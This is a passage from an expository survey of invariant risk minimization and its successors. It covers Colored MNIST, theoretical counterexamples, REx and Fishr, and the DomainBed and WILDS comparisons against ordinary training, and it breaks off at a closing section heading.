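The symptom's weight falls slowly because the penalty is very flat near the causal rule. A small weight b on the symptom reduces the total training error by about 60b, but if the weight on the pollutant adjusts to match, the squared derivatives in the penalty add up to only about 0.8b⁴. The penalty therefore needs a much larger coefficient than the error. In the paper's sample program, its coefficient is 100,000 times as large.

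### Why not robust optimization or feature matching?

Arjovsky and colleagues stressed that IRM differs from two existing approaches that also use several environments, *robust optimization* and the matching of feature distributions.

Robust optimization minimizes the error in the worst training environment, sometimes after subtracting a baseline so that the noisiest environment does not dominate. "Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, under mild conditions, the robust solution is also a stationary point, such as a minimum, of some weighted average of the training errors. Robust optimization is therefore equivalent to empirical risk minimization (ERM) with different weights on the environments.

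In the example, every weighted average of the two environments gives the symptom a weight between 10/11 and 20/21, so no reweighting brings it near zero. Robust optimization without baselines gives the symptom a weight of 20/21, more than ERM does, because the environment with s = 20 has the larger error.

Arjovsky describes the difference between robust optimization and IRM as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Robust optimization protects against conditions between those seen in training. IRM is designed to drop correlations that vary across the training conditions, which can also protect against conditions far outside that range.

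The other approach, common in domain adaptation, looks for features whose distribution is the same in every environment. It would fail in the example because the pollutant's variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method would have to discard the only input with a stable relation to the illness. No linear combination of the two inputs has the same variance in both environments, except the one that is always zero.

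Matching also fails under a simple label shift. Suppose half the examples are positive in the source and 90 percent are positive in the target. If the features have the same distribution in both, the model must predict "positive" equally often in both. A model that does so half the time can be right on at most 60 percent of the target examples, even if a model trained only on the source would have been nearly perfect. (The paper puts the limit at 20 percent, which is too low.)

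A refinement matches the distribution of the features separately for each label. This works under label shift but can fail if the mix of examples within a label changes, for instance if one environment has many more 7s among the high digits. IRM allows the feature distribution to change, as long as the average label given the features stays the same.

### The linear theorem

The penalty can enforce invariance only in the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem about when this implies invariance in all environments, for data of the form

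Y = γ·Z₁ + noise

X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

The model is given only X, a linear mixture of the hidden variables Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ must be recoverable from X. The noise has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, but Z₂ may be related to Z₁ and the noise in any way. For example, Z₁ could contain the causes of the label and Z₂ its effects.

Let d be the number of inputs and r the *rank* of the representation, which is the number of independent features it keeps. The theorem requires the training environments to be in *linear general position*, which means two things:

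- There are more than d − r + d/r environments.
- For every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[X·noise], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

If both conditions hold, a rank-r representation that gives an invariant predictor in the training environments also gives one in every other environment of this form.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learned weights differ from the causal ones by x. The vector for each environment then gives the correlation between the inputs and the predictor's errors there. If the classifier is optimal, its features cannot correlate with its errors, so the representation must map each of these vectors to zero. But a representation of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional subspace to zero, and the vectors span more dimensions than that, so the learned weights must be the causal ones.

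The second condition rules out environments that are too similar, such as two random halves of one dataset. "Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that the condition almost always holds if the environments' covariances vary freely. But real environments may differ in only a few ways, so the proof may not apply to them.

The theorem covers cases that the corresponding result for ICP does not. The data need not be Gaussian, the changes between environments can be of any kind, and the causes can be hidden in a mixture. But the theorem requires many environments. With 100 inputs, it requires more than 100 environments for a representation of rank 10 and more than 52 for one of rank 50. For the pollutant and the symptom, it requires more than three, though two were enough in the calculation above.

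Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski pointed out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that the theorem does not establish what rank the solution of the IRM problem will have. It therefore motivates the method without guaranteeing that it will work.

The paper has no such theorem for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would remove some of the wrong solutions, as in the linear case, but wrote that they had been unable to state a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds.

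Arjovsky's thesis, defended that December, includes a theorem for the nonlinear case that assumes general position. The number of environments must be at least the number of model parameters divided by the number of features. A network with a million parameters and 100 features would need 10,000 environments, and Arjovsky called the result "mostly illustrative".

He also proved that two environments can be enough in a special case. The label is binary and has a hidden cause and a hidden binary effect, and the input is some invertible function of that cause and effect. If the effect disagrees with the label at different rates in the two environments, then for almost all pairs of rates, every invariant representation discards the effect. This result applies to the full principle, not to the weaker test in IRMv1.

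### A comparison with invariant causal prediction

The researchers first tested IRM on a larger version of the three-variable example, with ten causes and ten effects of the label. They generated 1,000 samples from three environments and compared IRM with ERM and ICP in eight setups, which covered all combinations of three choices:

- whether hidden variables affected the causes, the label and the effects
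- whether the methods saw the variables themselves or a linear mixture of them
- whether the noise that varied between environments was in the label or in its effects

"Invariant Risk Minimization" reports how far each method's weights on the causes were from the true ones, and how much weight each method gave to the effects. IRM did best in all eight setups, and its errors were often at least ten times smaller than ERM's. ICP gave the effects little weight, as intended, but it also rejected most of the causes, so its weights on them were far off.

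The comparison shows that IRM can handle cases that ICP can't, but it is not a fair test of ICP on the problems ICP was designed for, because only one of the eight setups meets ICP's assumptions. That setup has no hidden variables, no mixing of the inputs and constant noise in the label.

### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on images, the researchers created *Colored MNIST* from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each image in three steps:

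1. Give the digits 0 to 4 a preliminary label of 0, and the digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 25 percent to get the final label.
3. Color the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colors with a probability that depends on the environment.

The probability of a swap is 20 percent in one training environment, 10 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. Color therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is usually wrong in the test. The table shows the probability that the label is 1 when the digit is between 5 and 9, assuming that both labels are equally common:

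| What the model uses | Training, 20% swapped | Training, 10% swapped | Test, 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and color, digit is red | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| Shape and color, digit is green | 43% | 25% | 96% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Only the last row stays the same, so an invariant predictor has to ignore color. The shape gives the wrong label in a quarter of the images, and nothing else in an image reveals which ones, so an invariant model can be right at most 75 percent of the time on new images. A model that used only color would average 85 percent accuracy in the training environments and 10 percent in the test.

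The researchers trained small neural networks ten times with each method. For comparison, they also trained one with ERM on images without color.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relied mostly on color and did much worse than guessing when the colors changed. Its training accuracy was above 85 percent, the most that color and shape allow on new images, so it had probably also memorized some of the random labels. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. IRM still used color to some extent, since its accuracy fell by four points from training to test, where it was six points below the grayscale model's.

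The numbers in Bottou's earlier talk were similar. According to MIT Technology Review's *deep learning could reveal why the world works the way it does*, ordinary training reached 84.3 percent accuracy when the color pattern stayed the same and 10 percent when it was reversed, while the new method reached about 70 percent in both cases.

These results show that a neural network can learn to ignore a misleading feature without being told which feature it is. They probably overstate how well IRM would do in practice because, as Kamath and colleagues noted, the IRM researchers used accuracy in the test environment to choose its settings. The linear theorem does not explain the success, because it does not cover randomly flipped labels and would require far more than two environments for images with hundreds of pixels.

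Colored MNIST also differs from the cow problem because its flipped labels make color the better predictor in training, so ERM would fail even with unlimited data. In the cow problem, an animal's shape identifies it almost perfectly, while the background predicts it correctly only 80 or 90 percent of the time. Arjovsky points out that with enough varied pictures, ERM would learn to use the shape. He suspects that large networks rely on the background because grass is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, and many different rules fit a limited set of pictures perfectly. He hoped that invariance would help here too, since it may take fewer pictures to discover that the link between cows and grass varies than to learn what a cow looks like, but Colored MNIST does not test this.

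## What theory and small experiments showed about invariant risk minimization, 2020–2021

Colored MNIST has only one misleading feature, so two environments are enough to expose it. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how many environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs when there are many misleading features, as in the background of a photograph.

### Counting environments

In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, which could stand for cow and camel. It produces two groups of features:

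stable features = y·m + noise

environmental features = y·mₑ + noise

The averages m are the same in every environment e, while mₑ and the noise around it vary. For example, the stable features could describe the animal and the environmental features could describe the scene. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and could in principle recover each one from it.

For linear mixtures, Rosenfeld's group proved that the IRM solution ignores the environmental features only if there are more environments than environmental features. An example with two environmental features, greenness and brightness, shows why. The table gives the average scores for cows, and the averages for camels are the negatives of these. The noise is equal everywhere.

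| | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With data from A and B, IRM would reject greenness alone, because it is a stronger sign of a cow in A, and brightness alone, because it is a stronger sign in B. But their sum is an equally strong sign in both countries, so the same classifier is optimal in both, and IRM would keep the sum because it improves predictions. Data from C would show that the sum is not an equally strong sign in every country. In a fourth country where both scores averaged −1 for cows, the sum would indicate the wrong animal.

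Each environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, so ruling out every combination takes more environments than environmental features. Photographs may have thousands of such features, but few datasets have thousands of environments. With too few environments, even a rule that uses nothing about the animal can pass IRM's test and make fewer training errors than the best rule based on the animal.

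### A rule that only looks invariant

Rosenfeld's group constructed a nonlinear counterexample to what Arjovsky and his co-authors had hoped, that each new environment would also remove some wrong solutions for neural networks. The environmental features of the training examples form a cloud of points for each label in each environment, and the construction places a ball around each cloud. The counterexample is a rule that uses only the stable features inside the balls and all the features everywhere else, as ordinary training (ERM) would.

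In high dimensions, nearly all the points in a cloud lie at about the same distance from its center. With 1,000 environmental features and balls about 22 percent larger than that distance, the proof guarantees that fewer than one training example in a trillion falls outside the balls. The rule therefore has almost no penalty, and no realistic dataset could distinguish it from the true invariant predictor. But if a new environment's clouds are far enough from the old ones, almost all its examples fall outside the balls, and the rule behaves like ERM. If the scene's relation to the label has also reversed, the rule can be wrong on nearly every example.

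The theorem shows that the IRM objective permits such a rule, but it does not show that training would find it. The construction also needs environments that hardly overlap. In Colored MNIST, red and green versions of every digit occur in both training environments, so the environments' data do not fall into separate balls.

A simpler version of the problem does seem to arise in training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM does much worse when the spurious correlation is very strong. A network can then learn features that barely overlap between environments, which leaves IRM little to compare because it compares environments only where their features take the same values.

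### The two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that does not require many features or separate environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, a digit bit x₁ and a color bit x₂. Each input and the label is either 1 or −1. The digit bit differs from the label with probability α in every environment, and the color bit differs from the label with probability β, which varies between environments.

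In the original experiment, α is 0.25 and β is 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and IRMv1 finds the right rule, 0.5·x₁. Kamath's group changed α to 0.1 and the β values to 0.2 and 0.25. This should be easier, because the digit is now the better predictor in both environments. The table shows the rule each method learns with unlimited data and half that rule's squared error.

| Method | Weight on digit | Weight on color | Error at β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
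|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full principle | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on color more than ERM does, and increasing the penalty makes this worse.

The reason is that IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the prediction would help. For a rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the check comes to

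w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂,

where a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. This has to hold for more than one value of b, so the terms with b must balance by themselves: 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. One way to achieve this is w₂ = 0, which ignores color. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a), and the equation then gives

w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

These two extra solutions satisfy the equation for every b, so adding environments would not remove them. They exist only if the digit agrees with the label more than about 85 percent of the time. In Colored MNIST it agrees 75 percent of the time, so the original experiment could not have revealed the problem.

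The extra solutions do not satisfy the full principle. When the digit bit is 1 and the color bit is −1, the IRMv1 rule predicts 0.29 in both environments, but the average label is 0.38 in one and 0.50 in the other. Predictions that are too high when the bits agree offset these low ones, so rescaling the rule does not help.

All three learned rules predict the same label for every input, because the digit has the largest weight in each. They differ only in confidence, so IRMv1 would lose no accuracy here, but the example shows that the practical penalty does not always enforce the principle.

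Kamath's group also showed that the invariance principle can lead to a poor rule. In another example, two rules are invariant, but the error of one varies between environments. If that rule has the lower error in training, IRM selects it, even though in the worst environment it is no better than always predicting zero.

### Colored MNIST again

Neural networks only partly reproduced the two-bit failure. Kamath and colleagues trained each method 100 times on Colored MNIST with random settings. On the original version, IRMv1 had a much lower test error than ERM. With the new values of α and β, the two did about equally well, whereas the theory predicted that IRMv1 would be worse.

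They then built a network that processes the digit and the color separately, which is closer to the two-bit example. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer, most of all when they made color the reliable feature and the digit the misleading one. The failure was harder to see with logistic error, the usual measure for classification.

### Which data chose the settings?

The settings for the original Colored MNIST result came from a random search of 50 trials. According to Kamath and colleagues, each trial trained with a penalty weight of 1 for 50 to 250 steps, then switched to a weight drawn from between 100 and 1,000,000. The winning trial switched to a weight of about 91,257 at step 190.

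The IRM researchers picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Kamath's group also tried selecting the network that did best on the training objective. On the original problem, the IRMv1 model selected this way had a clearly higher test error than a model that always predicts zero.

The usual alternative is to select models by their accuracy on held-out training examples, but color improves accuracy in both training environments, so this measure favors models that use color. Holding out a whole environment would leave only one for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

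Later researchers often kept the original procedure or its results. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) calls using test-environment data "not ideal" but does so for this version of Colored MNIST, and *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) does the same. *DivIL* (2025) reuses the weight of 91,257 for three different penalties. The original value is in some doubt, since *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) gives it as a million.

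If IRM's penalty weight is too small, the model still relies on color, and if it is too large, the model may ignore the input. An independent reproduction on GitHub, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, got close to the published accuracy after many attempts, but the results depended on the random seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50 percent accuracy.

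Limited data make this collapse more likely. In a two-bit problem with three environments, Kamath's group changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, an amount that random sampling could cause. No useful rule was then exactly invariant, so with an unlimited penalty the best solution was to predict zero. The penalty therefore has to be large, but not too large for the amount of data.

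### Approximate invariance and games

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, handled limited data by requiring invariance only approximately, and proved bounds on how many examples this version of IRM needs. Under covariate shift, IRM and ERM approach the same solution, and neither clearly needs less data. If the inputs include effects of the label, or share hidden causes with it, ERM can stay biased however much data it has, while IRM can come close to the right solution. Ahuja's group argues that IRM can have this advantage only if the environments overlap substantially.

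*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaced the penalty with a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with their average. The classifiers take turns reducing the error in their own environments. When none can improve, the average is an invariant predictor, even with nonlinear classifiers. In small experiments, the game's accuracy matched or exceeded IRM's and varied less between runs. The game avoids the rescaling shortcut, but since it looks for the same invariant predictors, it does not reduce the number of environments needed.

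### Risk extrapolation

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed making errors equal across the training environments. One version of their method minimizes a weighted sum of these errors, where some weights can be negative. With two environments, the weights might be 2 for the environment with the larger error and −1 for the other.

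In Colored MNIST, colors are swapped in 20 percent of images in one training environment and 10 percent in the other. Weighting a rule's errors in these environments by 2 and −1 gives its error when 30 percent of images are swapped (2 × 20 − 10 = 30). Weights of 8 and −7 give its error in the test environment, where 90 percent are swapped. Because each pair of weights sums to 1, a rule with equal errors in both training environments would have the same error in the test environment.

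Krueger's group found a second version, V-REx, simpler and more stable. It minimizes

average error + β × variance of the errors across environments,

where β is now the penalty weight. V-REx solves the two-bit problem on which IRMv1 fails, but it fails on the example of the pollutant, the illness and the symptom. There the noise in the illness has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the causal rule has unequal errors. The only linear rule with equal errors predicts that the illness equals the symptom. Its error is 1 in both environments, and rises to 81 if a drug reverses the symptom where the variance is 10.

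*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another condition, called MRI, which requires the average prediction among examples with the same label to be the same in every environment. On two versions of Colored MNIST, MRI had test errors of 0.64 and 0.29, compared with 0.69 and 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.58 and 0.24 for an ideal model. A model that always answers "50 percent" has an error of 0.69.

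The next table applies the three conditions to both small examples, assuming linear rules, unlimited data and an unlimited penalty.

| Condition | What must match across environments | Weights on digit and color | Weights on pollutant and symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | The best rescaling of the prediction | 0.63 and 0.33 | 1 and 0 |
| V-REx | The average error | 0.80 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| MRI | The average prediction for each label | 0.80 and 0 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
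| Desired rule | | 0.80 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

None of the methods succeeds on both. MRI uses the symptom because its relation to the illness is the same in both training environments. Choosing between these methods requires knowing something about how the environments differ, such as whether the noise in the label varies.

### The information bottleneck

None of these conditions solves the cow-on-the-beach problem if the animal's shape identifies it perfectly. A rule that uses only shape and a rule that uses both shape and grass can then both classify every training picture correctly, so there are no errors to compare between environments.

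*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* adds a penalty on the amount of information in the representation, which favors the rule that does not use the grass. For linear classification, the paper proves that the combination can succeed where invariance alone fails, if new environments do not differ too much from the old ones. The penalty adds another weight to tune, and it would favor the grass if the grass were the simpler of two perfect predictors.

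### Matching gradients

A *gradient* shows how a small change in each of a network's weights would change the error. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) penalized differences between the environments' average gradients. On Colored MNIST, their method reached 62 percent accuracy in the worst environment, compared with 59 percent for IRM and 17 percent for ERM. It worked only when each training step used all the data, so they could not apply it to larger image collections such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

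They also extended Rojas-Carulla's worst-case guarantee from subsets of the inputs to learned features. The guarantee still requires that for every environment, there is another possible one in which the rest of the input adds no information. For instance, a photographer could take the same picture of a dog in the same light, but in front of a green screen. If animals only appeared in their natural habitats, a model would do better to use the background.

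Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, compared how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each environment, and penalized differences in this variance. They reused the settings that the IRM researchers had chosen for Colored MNIST:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy on gray digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
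| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |

Fishr comes close to the 75 percent limit for an invariant model with settings that were not chosen for it, though they still came from a search that used the test environment. Larger errors produce larger gradients, so Fishr also makes the errors in different environments more equal. Part of its penalty is a version of V-REx's, so it probably has the same trouble when label noise varies. Fishr adds little to the computation needed to train a standard image network, and its developers also reported small gains over ERM on larger collections of photographs.

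### Larger networks

A large network can often fit its training data perfectly, which makes both its error and the IRM penalty zero in every environment, whatever features it uses. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proves that IRM reduces to ERM when a network overfits in this way, and reports that IRM methods did much worse with slightly larger networks or less data. It proposes computing the penalty over a range of plausible classifiers instead of a single one.

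The choice of penalty weight was still an open problem in 2025. That year, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong used a second network to set it. The second network is trained to increase the penalty, while the main network is trained to reduce the total loss. Accuracy in the worst test environment rose from IRM's 74.1 percent to 75.6 percent for recognizing smiles, and from 64.3 to 66.4 percent for classifying land from satellite data. Average error in predicting house prices was about a quarter lower than IRM's.

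The method still needs some tuning. Whenever the penalty is above zero, a higher weight increases it, so how far the weight rises depends on the second network's design and learning rate, which the researchers have to choose. They tested the method on seven datasets, and the largest network they trained was ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. They did not compare the method with ERM, so its gains over IRM do not show that it is better than ordinary training.

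## Large comparisons with ordinary training, 2020–2026

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), soon compared it with ordinary training (ERM) on more realistic images. They built DomainBed, a public testbed that runs many methods under the same conditions. The first version, from July 2020, included nine methods. The 2021 conference version included 14, and its results come from 58,000 trained networks.

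### DomainBed

DomainBed uses seven image collections, each divided into domains. It hides one domain, trains on the others, tests on the hidden one, and repeats this for every domain. It tries 20 random settings for each method and hidden domain, and runs the entire study three times. Except on the handwritten digits, every network starts as a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, pretrained on the large ImageNet collection.

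The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of ERM, IRM and CORAL. CORAL, which had the highest overall score of any method, penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features.

| Collection | Domains | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 color patterns | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
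| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 85.5 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 66.5 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from photos to quick drawings | 40.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 |

CORAL scored 0.9 points above ERM on average, but no method's gain over ERM was statistically significant. IRM scored 1.2 points below ERM. Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, the largest collection, where IRM's results also varied a lot between runs. On the other six collections, IRM trailed ERM by about a quarter of a point on average. These results suggest that IRM made little difference on most of the collections and worsened results on DomainNet.

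The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points. This helps explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better average results from ERM than earlier papers had reported for specialized methods. They acknowledge that some of those methods might also improve with a better implementation.

### Why the rule for choosing settings decides the ranking

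Every method has settings, such as IRM's penalty weight, and someone has to choose them without seeing the new domain. DomainBed compares three rules for doing this:

- Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. The table above uses this rule.
- Hold out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on the held-out domains.
- Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on pictures from the test domain. This "oracle" rule is not a fair test, but it shows whether the search found a good model at all.

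| Rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | CORAL, average | ERM, colors reversed | IRM, colors reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Held-out domains | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| Oracle | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 28.7 | 58.5 |

The last two columns show accuracy on the Colored MNIST domain where color usually indicates the wrong label. IRM looks no better than ERM under the first rule but is 30 points ahead under the third, the oracle rule. Both rules chose from the same 20 settings, so IRM had produced networks that mostly ignored color. The first rule did not select them because using color raises accuracy in both training domains.

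In the first version of DomainBed, this was enough to change the overall ranking. IRM scored 66.0 to ERM's 67.0 under the first rule, but 69.2 to ERM's 68.9 under the oracle. In the 2021 version, IRM scored below ERM under all three rules, largely because its oracle score on DomainNet fell from 36.0 to 28.0.

Any rule for choosing settings depends on an assumption about the new domain. For the first rule, the assumption is that the new domain resembles the training domains, which IRM's users doubt. For the second, it is that the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another. The second rule also needs many domains to work well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete. Their other main claim, that no method beat ERM by more than one point, conflicts with their results for the second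 rule, where CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points.

### WILDS

The DomainBed datasets are a strange test of practical value because, as its developers noted, anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect cartoons to train on. They suggested images from different hospitals as a better test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts of that kind, between hospitals, cameras, countries, users and other real settings. It includes only datasets on which ERM did clearly worse after the shift.

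They compared ERM with IRM, CORAL and Group DRO, a form of robust optimization that concentrates on the training domain with the largest error. Three of the datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | Measure | ERM, familiar setting | ERM, after the shift | IRM, after the shift | Group DRO, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumors in tissue slides | Accuracy in a new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
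| iWildCam: animals in camera-trap photos | Score averaged over species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | Accuracy on the worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

For CivilComments, the "familiar" figure is the average over all comments.

On Camelyon17, IRM (91.6 percent) and Group DRO (93.7 percent) were about as accurate as ERM on new samples from the training hospitals, but their accuracy fell more than ERM's in the new hospital. Results varied by six to eight points between runs, so IRM's six-point deficit there could partly be chance, but its deficit on the camera traps is too large to be explained by chance. IRM did worse than ERM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues could apply it.

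The exception, CivilComments, is weak evidence for invariance. Its test groups, such as comments that mention Muslims, also appear in the training data, and some are rare. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the largest error, and Koh's implementation of IRM also sampled rare groups more often. The researchers attribute IRM's gain to that extra sampling.

Koh's group chose settings by performance on another unseen domain, such as a fourth hospital, so these results, unlike the main DomainBed results, do not depend on a rule that favors training accuracy. The group found that this method worked at least as well as using held-out data from the training domains. On Camelyon17, the search still picked the smallest IRM penalty available, and there was no sign in the data from the training and tuning hospitals that more invariance would help.

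A little data from the new hospital helped far more than any of the methods. Adding one of its ten slides to the training data raised ERM's accuracy on the other nine from 71.0 to 82.9 percent.

### Causal features in tables

Image benchmarks can't test the causal claim directly, because nobody knows which features of a picture cause its label. Tables of survey answers or medical records have named columns, so a researcher can try to pick out the causes by hand. Nastl and Hardt did this in 2024 for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had training domains and a new domain, such as another region or group of people.

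They grouped the features using background knowledge. The strictest set contained features that clearly influence the label, and a wider set added features that arguably do. They then trained standard models on each set and on all the features.

Models trained on all the columns were more accurate than models trained only on the causal columns, as expected in the training domains, but also in the new ones. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domains. Methods designed to find invariant predictors did no better than standard models trained on the causal columns, and algorithms that search for causes in data either failed to run or chose columns that predicted no better.

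The sorting of features is open to objection, partly because a single survey column may be both cause and effect. Poor health can lower a person's income, for example, and low income can harm health. Nastl and Hardt tested how much sorting errors matter by changing which features counted as causal, and their conclusion held.

The unrecorded causes that Machlanski and colleagues warned about are a more serious problem, because relabeling the recorded columns does not account for them.

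We can see the effect in a small example. Let illness equal exposure to a pollutant plus an unrecorded factor plus noise, where the factor and the noise each have variance 1. A symptom equals the illness plus further noise of variance 1. In a new region, the average of the unrecorded factor rises by 2:

| Inputs | Error in training | Error in the new region |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 2 | 6 |
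| Exposure and symptom | 0.67 | 1.11 |

The first model includes every recorded cause, yet its error grows much more, because only the symptom reflects the change in the hidden factor. A result like Nastl and Hardt's is therefore compatible with the theory, but it still counts against the practical advice to drop non-causal columns, since real tables usually lack some causes too.

### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

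Defenders of invariance can also argue that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in 2020 that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. Such datasets may have no misleading feature whose relation to the label reverses between domains.

A pattern called *accuracy on the line* supports this defense. In a 2021 paper of that name, John Miller, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy after a shift. With suitably scaled axes, the points lay close to a straight line on several benchmarks, including the camera-trap and satellite pictures from WILDS. Models that did better on familiar data also did better after the shift, even though they differed in architecture, settings and amount of training data. The relationship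 was much weaker on Camelyon17.

In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued that many benchmarks with accuracy on the line, where test accuracy rises with training accuracy, are misspecified. Colored MNIST shows why. In training, color gives the right label 85 percent of the time and shape 75 percent. If color is right in 80 percent of the test images, a model that uses only color scores 80 percent and one that uses only shape scores 75. The correlation between color and label has weakened, but the model that relies on it still scores higher. The shape model scores higher only if color is right less than 75 percent of the time, and then accuracy is no longer on the line because the model that does better in training does worse in the test.

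A strong upward line is therefore a sign that dropping spurious features would not help on that benchmark. Salaudeen's group concluded that most popular benchmarks cannot show whether a method removes spurious correlations, and that researchers should use benchmarks without such a line.

The argument explains why a method that worked as intended could fail to beat ERM, but it does not show that the existing methods work as intended. Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions to the line, and IRM did not beat ERM there either. The WILDS shifts come from real hospitals, cameras and users, so if misleading features seldom reverse in such data, people who face similar shifts have little reason to give up accuracy for protection against a reversal. The case for invariance is then strongest where a reversal is plausible and would be harmful, and an average over convenient datasets is weak evidence about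 such cases.

### What ordinary training learns

Two studies from 2022 suggest that a network trained with ERM often learns the right features but gives them the wrong weights, whereas *Invariant Risk Minimization* assumed that it learns the wrong features. Both studies examined the network's last layer, which adds up the weighted features to make a prediction.

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson tested ERM on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. ERM did badly on birds with the unusual background. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose from about 75 to about 93 percent, matching methods that train the entire network to be robust. The network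 had already learned what the birds look like, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who had earlier shown how many environments IRM needs, found something similar on the kind of data DomainBed uses. They trained a network with ERM, froze its features, and refitted only the last layer on data that included the test domain. The refitted network did very well on that domain. They concluded that the bottleneck was learning a robust way to combine features, rather than learning the features themselves.

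This fits the Camelyon17 result, where a single slide from the new hospital made a large difference. It also changes Arjovsky's explanation for why networks misclassify cows on beaches, which was that grass is easier to learn than the shape of a cow. Networks may well learn both but give more weight to the grass.

Kirichenko's group needed pictures in which the background no longer predicted the bird, and Rosenfeld's group needed labels from the test domain. A learner with neither still has to work out which features to trust, which is the problem IRM was meant to solve. But the studies do suggest that solving it with a few well-chosen examples takes fewer resources than applying a penalty to the entire network.

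### The record up to 2026

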